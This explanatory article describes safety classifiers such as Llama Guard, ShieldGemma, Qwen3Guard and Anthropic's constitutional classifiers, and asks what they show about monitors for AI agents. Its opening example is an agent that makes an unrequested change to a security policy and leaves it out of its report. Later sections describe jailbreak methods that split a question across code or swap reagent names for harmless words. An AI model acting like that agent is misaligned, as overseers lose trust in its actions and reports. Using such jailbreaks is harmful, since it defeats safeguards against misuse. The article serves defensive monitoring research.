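# Small safety classifiers such as Llama Guard as precedents for AI control monitors

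## What safety classifiers and control monitors are

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or not allowed under a set of rules. Companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots to catch harmful requests and answers. A control monitor does a related job for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The monitor scores the record of what an agent did so that a developer can block a dangerous action or send it to a person for review.

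Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a web page that looks like a bank's login screen and forwards whatever people type into it. The classifier has to predict whether the user intends harm. The user probably does, but a security firm might want the same page to test a client's staff, so any mention of targets or permission matters.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move some staff accounts into a new unit of its directory. The agent moves them but also loosens the security policy that covers those accounts, and its final report mentions only the move. Nobody asked for anything harmful, and administrators change security policies every day. The monitor has to determine whether anyone requested this change and whether the report omitted anything the agent did.

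Both cases follow material in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026), which covers both kinds of classifier. Its instructions for chat list fake login pages as something to block and authorised security testing as something to allow. Its instructions for agents tell the model to compare what the user requested, what the agent did and what the agent reported. Benign and suspicious descriptions can be similar. A prompt for grading summaries of agent transcripts lists "adjusted the policy to align with the new OU" (organisational unit) as benign and "made an unrequested modification to the security policy" as suspicious.

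The login page is an example of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm. Sabotage is deliberate harmful action by an AI system against the people it works for. The policy change might be sabotage or a blunder, which is one reason sabotage is harder to label than misuse. The transcript, which the monitor reads, records the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results.

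A guard model is a safety classifier that a developer makes by fine-tuning a language model (training it further on examples of one task). The developer usually publishes the weights so that others can run it. A trusted model, usually a weaker one, is a model that its developers judge unlikely to be plotting against them. In control monitoring, the developer assumes that the agent may not deserve that trust, so they have something else read the agent's work and act on the most suspicious parts.

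### Scores and thresholds

Most of these classifiers produce a number before they produce a verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and first assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained Meta's guard model to begin its verdict with "safe" or "unsafe", and they read the score from the probability of that first token. Google's guard models, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) introduced, answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text breaks a rule. In its simplest setting their score is

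score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.54, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. Martin and Roger use the same ratio with the tokens 1 and 0. When a classifier covers several categories of harm, developers commonly use the highest category score as the score for the whole text.

The operator then picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A text that scores 0.10 is flagged at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.5, with no change in the model. The operator also chooses what happens after a flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rescores a chatbot's answer at every token and cuts it off once the score exceeds the threshold. In the guide to its moderation service, OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals and not as automatic blocks, because even a refusal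 can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

A classifier score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of harm. Perspective API is a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), its makers normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real comment section. The paper also says that researchers chose thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrated the newer model's scores to reflect likelihood. OpenAI still warns in its guide that rules built on those scores may need recalibration as the model changes.

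### Measures of error

How well a classifier works depends heavily on how rare harmful cases are. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. The table below applies the self-harm rate to a million prompts, using a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

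| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Harmless | 9,996 | 989,604 | 999,600 |
| Total | 10,356 | 989,644 | 1,000,000 |

The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- The base rate is how often the harmful case occurs in the traffic: 400 in 1,000,000, or 0.04%.
- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags: 360 of 400, or 90%.
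- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 9,996 of 999,600, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 360 of 10,356, or about 3.5%.

A reviewer checking these flags meets nearly 28 false alarms for every real case. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. Published test sets are much closer to that balance. For example, about 48% of the prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled for Llama Guard were unsafe. At a base rate of 0.04%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.036% for half of the flags to be real. If deliberate sabotage by agents is rarer than self-harm content in chat, a control monitor needs an even lower false positive rate.

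Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right, hides the problem. The classifier in the table is about 99.0% accurate, and one that never flagged anything would reach 99.96%. Markov and colleagues ran into this when they audited their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high because almost everything was harmless. They drew a special sample for each category instead, with ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the model thought more likely undesired than not, and computed F1 on it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

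F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high. For the table it comes to about 0.07.

All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. Raising the threshold generally means fewer false alarms but more missed harmful cases. Two curves show this trade-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. The area under it, called AUROC or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is called AUPRC. Guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate: about 0.48 on a set like Llama Guard's, and 0.0004 on the traffic in the table. An AUPRC from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to performance on another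 with a different share of harmful cases.

Inan and colleagues preferred AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps an operator choose a threshold. AUPRC requires a score, so they used precision, recall and F1 for systems that returned only a verdict. AUPRC and F1 values are not interchangeable. For example, on ToxicChat, a public set of real user queries to a chatbot, Google's smallest guard model has an AUPRC of 0.778 and an F1 of 0.704 at its best threshold.

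AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it includes performance at false positive rates no operator would accept. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger use a measure they call logAUC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the lower rates. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the million prompts in the table would produce about 1,000 false positives, compared with 360 true positives.

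### From comment moderation to guard models

Safety classifiers grew out of tools for policing online comments. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to detect "toxicity", roughly defined as rudeness or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service was free, scored short texts without their context and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw will switch it off at the end of 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

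OpenAI's 2022 moderation model applied content moderation to text going into and out of language models. Markov and colleagues built it from a small GPT model with a separate output for each of eight categories, and trained it partly on OpenAI's own traffic. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled texts broke a rule, so they used the current version of the model to pick likely violations and uncertain cases for people to label. About 40% of those texts broke a rule. The launch post, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022), described the service as an example of using AI to help people supervise AI, which is close to the idea behind a control monitor.

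Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. Inan and colleagues criticised existing tools for not treating the user's text and the chatbot's text as separate problems, enforcing only one fixed policy each, not letting developers retrain them, and running on small, older models. In their paper's example of the first problem, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning in Llama Guard's taxonomy, the list of harm categories that the classifier is trained to recognise.

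*ShieldGemma* followed in July 2024 with models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). The smaller models are meant for live filtering, where delay and cost matter. Like Llama Guard, all three models learned from labelled examples.

In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic described classifiers aimed more narrowly at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They trained the classifiers on machine-generated conversations based on a constitution, a set of written rules on permitted and restricted content. The same labelled data could train linear probes, very small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal activations as input. Sharma and colleagues remark that a developer could rewrite the constitution to cover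 threats from a misaligned model, although their experiments concern misuse.

The most recent of the main cases is gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), which reads the developer's policy at the time of use and reasons about it before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples. Reasoning takes time and computing power, so in some fields OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier with high recall, which passes relevant content to the larger, internal version of the tool.

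### The question for control monitors

A control monitor may have to be small, cheap and weaker than the agent it watches. Agents produce long transcripts, and a developer who pays for the agent's work pays again each time a monitor reads it. If the developer fears that the strongest available model is scheming, using a second copy of it as the monitor provides little assurance, and a weaker model may be the only one they can reasonably trust. That model then has to judge work it might not be able to do itself.

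A developer can improve such a monitor in broadly two ways. One is to train it specially, on labelled transcripts or on related tasks such as spotting misuse. The other is to wait for general progress to produce small models that follow instructions and reason better, then prompt one of those. Martin and Roger observe that misuse classifiers are typically either prompted models or models fine-tuned for one task, while control monitors are typically prompted models that rely on general ability.

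If special training improves monitors a lot, a developer could keep using an older, trusted model for longer as agents improve, though it would need to collect the right data. If nearly all the gains come from general ability, monitors will improve only as models become more capable, which may also make them harder to trust. The classifiers built since 2023 provide the most evidence on what special training can do for a small model, but almost all of that evidence concerns misuse.

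## Llama Guard and ShieldGemma: training on labelled examples

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to check conversations with chatbots for unsafe content. Every prompt has four parts. The first specifies whether to check the user's messages or the chatbot's. The second is a taxonomy of numbered categories, each with a plain description of what it includes and excludes. The third is the conversation, which can run to several turns. The fourth sets the output format, which is "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, after "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

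In the tiger example from the previous section, Llama Guard responds to the suggestion to rob a zoo with "unsafe" and then "O3", the code for criminal planning in that prompt. Inan and colleagues could use one model for both users' and chatbots' messages because only the wording of the prompt differs. The score from the first token covers the whole taxonomy. To score a single category, an operator lists only that category in the prompt and uses the first token's score again, which takes one run per category.

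The original taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Some of the rules are hard to guess from these names. Criminal planning covers only content that fits no other category. When a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, any answer without links to suitable health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is supportive.

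### The labels

Inan and colleagues started from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. They kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some of which cooperated and some of which refused. Meta's red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) then labelled each message and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. Inan and colleagues randomly split the resulting 13,997 labelled pairs 3:1, with about 10,500 for training and 3,500 for testing.

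| Category | Labelled prompts | AUPRC on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 0.927 |
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 0.857 |
| Controlled substances | 566 | 0.944 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 0.692 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 0.798 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 89 | 0.842 |
| Safe | 7,228 | – |

The number of labelled examples in a category poorly predicts Llama Guard's accuracy in it. The model did better on controlled substances than on criminal planning, which had seven times as many examples, and worst on sexual content, which had three times as many as self-harm. The self-harm result is uncertain because the split leaves only about 22 such prompts for testing. Still, a plausible explanation is that Llama 2 had already learned to recognise drugs and weapons from its general training, and the labels mainly had to show which content Meta considered unsafe.

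Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, with 7 billion parameters, because it would be cheaper to run. They trained it for only 500 steps, about one pass through the data, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

They also altered the training prompts so that developers could later switch categories off. A model that always saw the same six categories might learn to ignore the list and flag any harm. For some examples, they removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. For others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for help with a burglary becomes "safe" under a list that covers only weapons and sexual content. They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not memorise which code went with which harm. The paper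 does not compare models trained with and without these changes, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

### Results under Meta's rules and other people's

Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service each outperformed the other on data labelled under its own company's rules. On Meta's test prompts, Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's service and 0.728 for Perspective. On the 1,680 texts that OpenAI had published to test moderation tools, OpenAI's service was slightly ahead, with 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847.

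Much of OpenAI's deficit on Meta's prompts comes from harms that its service was not designed to cover. On guns and illegal weapons, for example, it had an AUPRC of 0.035. The overall gap is therefore weak evidence that Meta had a better method.

The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative because Inan and colleagues could prompt it to do the same job. GPT-4 caught 94.7% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's test set and Llama Guard caught 86.4%, but 28% of GPT-4's flags were wrong, compared with 12% of Llama Guard's. Llama Guard's F1 was 0.872 and GPT-4's was 0.816. In 2023, training on about 10,500 labelled pairs could make a 7-billion-parameter model outperform one of the strongest general models on a fixed set of rules. However, the test examples came from the same source and labellers as the training examples, which favoured Llama Guard.

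None of the three moderation tools had been trained on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot queries. Llama Guard scored an AUPRC of 0.626, OpenAI's service 0.588 and Perspective 0.532. Some of Llama Guard's drop from 0.945 may not be due to the change of rules, since AUPRC also depends on what share of the texts are harmful.

There were two ways to adapt Llama Guard to new rules, and changing the prompt was the easier one. On OpenAI's dataset, the model scored 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions. Adding two to four examples per category, including safe texts that resembled unsafe ones, raised the score to 0.872, higher than that of OpenAI's own service.

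The other way was to train Llama Guard further. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both it and the original Llama 2 on portions of ToxicChat's training data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama 2's performance with all of it, so the earlier training had carried over to a different taxonomy. This is encouraging for training a monitor on a related task, although both tasks here involved harmful text in chat.

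Without any fine-tuning, Llama 2 produced only malformed answers on ToxicChat, so the Llama Guard paper sets its AUPRC to zero. This score is weak evidence about whether Llama 2 could recognise harm, because the model had not learned to answer in the required format. Part of what Llama Guard learned from the labelled examples was probably that format.

### ShieldGemma's synthetic examples

Google's team used machine-written text to reduce human labelling. It prompted Gemini, its main language model, to list harmful topics and subtopics, and typical uses of a chatbot such as emails and reports. Another prompt combined these with a harm type and a place. For example, combining chefs, stereotypes, a report, hate speech and the UK produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. The team generated 50,000 user messages and 50,000 pairs of message and reply.

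The team then expanded the set to 134,000 examples. One model read a batch of examples and suggested how to make them more varied or difficult, and another wrote new examples that followed the suggestions. This added 20,000 examples, and the team took another 14,000 from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

Labelling all of them would have been expensive, and many were near-duplicates or easy cases. *ShieldGemma* describes how the team chose which ones to label:

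1. A small language model turned each text into a vector of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped texts with similar vectors.
2. An earlier Gemma model estimated the probability p that each text broke a rule. The distance |p − 0.5| measured how certain the model was.
3. The team selected the texts with the smallest distances, but kept 10% with large ones in case the model was confidently wrong.
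4. It drew from the clusters in turn until it had 15,000 texts.

Three human raters labelled each text, and the team used the majority label. Human labels mattered because a prompt designed to produce a harmful message does not always produce one. The team used 10,500 examples for training, to match the amount Meta had used, and set aside 4,500 for testing. It also had a model make copies of examples, replacing terms for one gender, religion or ethnic group with terms for another. Each copy kept the original example's label, and people checked the copies for errors.

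ShieldGemma's prompt contains one rule at a time, so checking four rules takes four runs. The general formula for the score is

score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α).

The operator can raise T or α to pull scores towards 0.5. In the example from the previous section, where P(Yes) was 0.06 and P(No) was 0.54, setting α to 0.1 with T at 1 moves the score from 0.10 to 0.20. The paper's results use T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the simple ratio.

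With the same amount of training data, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an average AUPRC 10.8 points above Llama Guard's on the OpenAI and ToxicChat sets. Even the 2-billion-parameter version scored 0.778 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard. Google started from a newer model, Gemma 2, that already followed instructions, and selected its examples differently. The paper does not test Gemma 2 without the special training, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

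Larger ShieldGemma models did only slightly better on the two external test sets. The 9-billion-parameter model's average AUPRC was 1.2 points higher than the 2-billion-parameter model's, and the 27-billion-parameter model's was 1.7 points higher. All of the largest model's gain came from ToxicChat, one of the two sets. On Google's own test prompts, the largest model scored 0.883, slightly below the smallest model's 0.887.

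### Later versions

According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a model card (the description a developer publishes with a model), the third version of Llama Guard reused the first version's English training data. Meta added human and synthetic examples for new categories, tool use and seven more languages. To reduce false alarms, it also added harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* describes a smaller version with about a billion parameters, and its *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision* describes a larger one that also reads images. By then Meta had replaced its original six categories with hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

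Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, classifies both text and images. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, according to the company's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. Each of Scout's expert layers has one shared block that processes every token and sixteen others that each process only some tokens. Meta kept only the shared blocks from these layers and trained the remaining 12 billion parameters mostly on data from the Llama Guard 3 models.

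On Meta's in-house English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe responses, with a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 score of 61%, all averaged over thirteen equally weighted categories. Averaging the first Llama Guard's F1 scores for responses across its six categories gives about 77%. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but having more categories probably made the task harder. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require current facts that Llama Guard 4 lacks.

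The model's fourteenth category, abuse of code interpreters, covers denial-of-service attacks, escapes from containers (the sealed environments in which code runs) and attempts to gain extra privileges. Of the fourteen categories, it is the closest to what a control monitor is meant to detect, but the published averages exclude it.

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) introduced a 4-billion-parameter model that classifies only images, under three rules, so it did not replace the text models. A version of Gemini wrote the training labels, a job previously done by human raters, using the written rules and a few examples as a guide. Google also generated images from prompts that the first ShieldGemma and a much larger Gemini-based judge classified differently. These borderline cases raised F1 by roughly 2.5 points on dangerous content and violence but made no difference on sexual content.

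The same paper also tests the model before fine-tuning, which the first paper did not do. Given only the rules, Gemma 3 had an F1 between 80% and 85% on Google's three test sets. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 94%, a gain of five to ten points on the rules for which Google had trained the model. Llama 2 had failed to give usable answers without fine-tuning, so the starting point had risen a great deal in less than two years, although results on images and chat are not directly comparable.

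The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba worked on a much larger scale. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes text classifiers in three sizes, trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Some of these came in pairs with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the model would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Models trained to be safe rarely write harmful answers, so the team used models without safety training to generate them. It labelled the data largely by a vote among bigger Qwen models, whose verdicts had an F1 above 0.9 against a set labelled by people. A small guard model trained on such labels partly learns to reproduce a larger model's judgement.

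The Qwen team also tested the earlier guard models. The table gives average F1, in per cent, over seven English test sets for prompts and seven for responses. Qwen3Guard has strict and loose settings, and its rows show averages calculated from the published strict scores.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 67.5 |
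| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 70.4 | 62.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 0.6 billion | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 8 billion | 86.2 | 83.6 |

Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 in Qwen's tests, whereas Meta found that it matched or beat version 3 overall. Meta measured both against its own taxonomy, while Qwen used public test sets with various other taxonomies. Size again made little difference within a family, and a thirteenfold increase in Qwen3Guard's parameters added two points or less. Qwen was also testing its own product against competitors. The report's headline average for the largest Qwen3Guard on prompts is 90.0, but that figure uses the better of the two settings for each test set. With either setting fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an existing guard model.

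Meta appears to have stopped developing its Llama Guard line. The Llama 4 collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, last changed in April 2025. A year later Meta released Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a "clean break" from Llama and Fortune (2026) described as primarily an in-house tool. Meta returned to publishing weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model for running agents on a personal computer. Meta checked Muse Glimmer against its own safety framework, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). It does not seem to have released a Llama Guard 5 or a guard model based on Muse.

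### Familiar harms and changing rules

Llama Guard needed only about 10,500 labelled examples to perform well under Meta's rules, and Google got good results with ShieldGemma from the same number. Both teams were working on harms that people have written about at length, and both could draw on prompts from Anthropic. Their labellers could also usually judge a message from the conversation alone. Labelled examples of sabotage are harder to get, because few real cases exist and a labeller may need to understand the agent's whole task to recognise one.

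A change of rules was a bigger problem than a shortage of labels. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3Guard's two settings, because they can be compared using the same model and test texts. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. The strict setting treats these texts as unsafe, and the loose setting treats them as safe. To create the label, the team split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked the texts on which the two models disagreed as controversial.

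On Aegis, a test set with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4% in its strict setting and 76.0% in its loose one. On ToxicChat, the loose setting scores higher, at 82.8% against 68.9%. Using the wrong setting for a test set therefore lowers F1 by about 14 or 15 points, several times the gain that *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows from using a larger model. A low score on someone else's test set may mean that a classifier misses harm, or only that its developers used a different threshold for what counts as harmful.

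Changing the threshold can correct for a policy that is stricter or looser overall, but it cannot add a harm that the developer left out. To add one, Llama Guard's users could rewrite the taxonomy or supply examples, and the gains on OpenAI's set suggest that a few well-chosen examples helped more than a description. Newer small classifiers rely more on the written rules. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) presents a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads an operator's policy and scores several categories in a single run.

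## Constitutional classifiers: training on generated conversations

Constitutional classifiers, like Llama Guard, start from written rules. An operator of Llama Guard puts the taxonomy into the prompt every time the model runs, whereas Anthropic gives its constitution to another language model, which writes the conversations that the classifier learns from. When the rules change, Anthropic can generate new conversations and retrain the classifier without collecting examples by hand.

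Sharma and colleagues first prompted ordinary models to act as classifiers. They switched to fine-tuning because it let them correct weaknesses systematically, and because a small specialised model can cost much less to run than a large general one.

### Writing the rules

Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution that covers chemical weapons. It restricts conversations about acquiring, making, formulating or delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, a category in the Chemical Weapons Convention for substances with little or no peaceful use. It also restricts advice on getting around export controls and suppliers' checks.

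The list of permitted content is longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as how soap works; harmless content on other subjects, such as gardening advice; and harmful content unrelated to chemistry, such as writing ransomware. The classifier should let ransomware through because it is meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

The rules need to describe permitted content as well as restricted content. For example, the restricted list includes developing "targeting or release systems" for a chemical weapon, and the permitted list includes developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier trained only on the weapons conversations could learn to treat the words "release system" as a warning sign. Conversations generated from the software rule contain the same words but are labeled "harmless", so the words alone no longer predict the label.

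To measure how much the permitted list helps, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the text generated from it, leaving a fixed pool of ordinary text as the only harmless examples. Including the list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, probably because harmless examples let the operator set a lower threshold. If a classifier gives high scores to school chemistry, the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, and more attacks get through.

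Removing any one of the three parts also made the classifiers worse. In early experiments, the team reduced false alarms by checking which subjects one version wrongly flagged, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

### Generating the conversations

The generator is a helpful-only model, which Anthropic trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. It writes queries that cover all the categories in the constitution, with both harmful and harmless answers to each query.

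Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. Refusals labeled "harmful" in the training data would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful, so another prompted model filters them out. Google used human raters to catch such failures in ShieldGemma's data, but Anthropic's pipeline relies on automatic filters.

Next, the team translates and paraphrases the examples, changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot), wraps the examples in known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. Each example can keep its label because the changes preserve its meaning. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when the team trained them on more kinds of variation or on more data.

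The team can also add attacks invented by a helpful-only model. They give the model descriptions of known jailbreaks and ask it to outline a new attack, which may run over several turns, and then to fill in the outline stage by stage. At first, many attacks that seemed to succeed had produced something harmful without answering the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model wrote when asked directly. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions on the same subjects, such as what sarin gas is.

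It is unclear how much the invented attacks contribute. They improved the first classifiers, which outsiders then spent thousands of hours attacking. But the team left the attacks out of the training data for the improved chemical-weapons classifiers, because the accompanying harmless questions were too close to the restricted categories and made the labels noisy. When the team did include the attacks and harmless questions, the two together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

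The last ingredient is a pool of ordinary harmless text. Anthropic took this from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

Classifiers built on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, did better than those built on a model already trained as a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's safety training conflicted with the constitution. For example, a chatbot may have learned to treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution restricts only explosives that involve chemical weapons.

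In early 2025, this training helped more than using a larger model. The improved classifiers, fine-tuned from Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as a prompted classifier, even when Sonnet could reason first or had 32 examples in its prompt. The test included types of attack absent from the classifiers' training data, but the harm was the one they had trained on.

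### Stopping an answer midway

The 2025 system has one classifier for the user's input and another for the chatbot's output. The input classifier works much like Llama Guard. Its prompt template describes the task, includes the conversation and ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was". The model's prediction of the next word is the verdict. The input classifier also flags any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, because the output classifier might not be able to read an encoded answer.

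Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, which is why the output classifier rescores it at every token. Sharma and colleagues added a value head, a small layer that converts the model's internal state at token n into a number z_n. The sigmoid function then turns this number into a score between 0 and 1:

s_n = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_n)).

The score after token n predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful, based only on the first n tokens. In the team's tests, classifying by predicting the next word, as the input classifier does, was more accurate, but they used a value head for the output because it made streaming simpler.

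Each training answer has T tokens and a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training minimises the loss

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_n), summed over n = 1, …, T.

L_NTP is the next-token loss, which measures how well the model still predicts the text. It acts as a regulariser by discouraging the model from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. It equals −ln(p_n) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_n) for a harmless one.

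The two natural choices for p_n are the per-token score s_n and the cumulative maximum, which is the highest score so far. The table shows the summed cross-entropy under each choice for a three-token answer with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Choice of p_n | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Loss if harmless | Loss if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.53 | 4.27 |
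| Cumulative maximum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.51 | 3.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would stop this answer at the second token and could not reverse that decision. The cumulative maximum reflects this. If the answer was harmless, it penalises the false alarm at every later token as well. If the answer was harmful, the low score at the third token has no effect, since the user would never have seen that token.

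The drawback is that each term of the cumulative maximum provides a training signal only to the highest-scoring token so far. This can make training unstable. Per-token scores provide a signal at every position, so Sharma and colleagues started with them and gradually switched:

p_n = (1 − ω) · s_n + ω · max(s_1, …, s_n).

The weight ω begins at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

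A classifier may detect a harmful answer only after some of the harmful information has appeared. To check for this, the team took about 10,000 answers to jailbreaks and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. A language model flagged 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, as already containing harmful information.

Labelling every prefix with the verdict on the whole answer also teaches the classifier to treat harmless openings as suspicious. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. For the shared opening, the losses add up to −ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. A monitor trained on labelled transcripts would have the same problem, because an agent may do hours of ordinary work before one harmful action.

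Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, describe a way around this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first average z over 16 tokens, so that one odd token matters less. Then they weight each position's cross-entropy by

w_n = exp(z_n / τ) / Σ exp(z_m / τ),

where z is now the averaged value and the sum covers all the positions in the text. With τ = 1, the value they used, a position with z = 4 (a score of 0.98) has almost 3,000 times the weight of one with z = −4 (a score of 0.02). The classifier can therefore give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is still expensive. This loss worked better than both the cumulative maximum and the gradual switch. The team made the comparison only with linear probes, so a full language model might not benefit as much.

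### Reading the answer with its question

The 2025 output classifier read the chatbot's answer without the user's question. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this by making the question and the answer each look harmless on their own.

One attack hid a dangerous question in a computer program whose functions each returned a few words of it. The attacker asked the chatbot to join the words and answer the resulting question, putting brackets between all the letters of the answer. The input classifier had to find the question among ordinary code, and the output classifier had to read garbled text.

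Another attack replaced sensitive words with harmless ones. In one case the attackers had the chatbot refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The answer then read like a recipe to anyone who had not seen the instructions.

The January 2026 design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The classifier first checks the question alone, as the input classifier did. It then checks each new batch of tokens as the chatbot writes, in the context of everything before it. The system stores its earlier computation, so it does not process the question again each time.

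For the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, without special training. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but used about 50% more compute. The input classifier had already learned to recognise ciphers, and a hidden question often looked like a cipher once the chatbot put the pieces together. Later versions offset the extra compute by first screening the traffic with classifiers that needed less of it.

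Llama Guard's prompt already contained the conversation, and control monitors need to see the user's request for a similar reason.

### An open-weight version

Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, and it left some details out of the 2025 paper for security reasons. In July 2026 the US company Astroware AI published two small classifiers based on the same approach, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents them as the first open-weight implementation of the approach.

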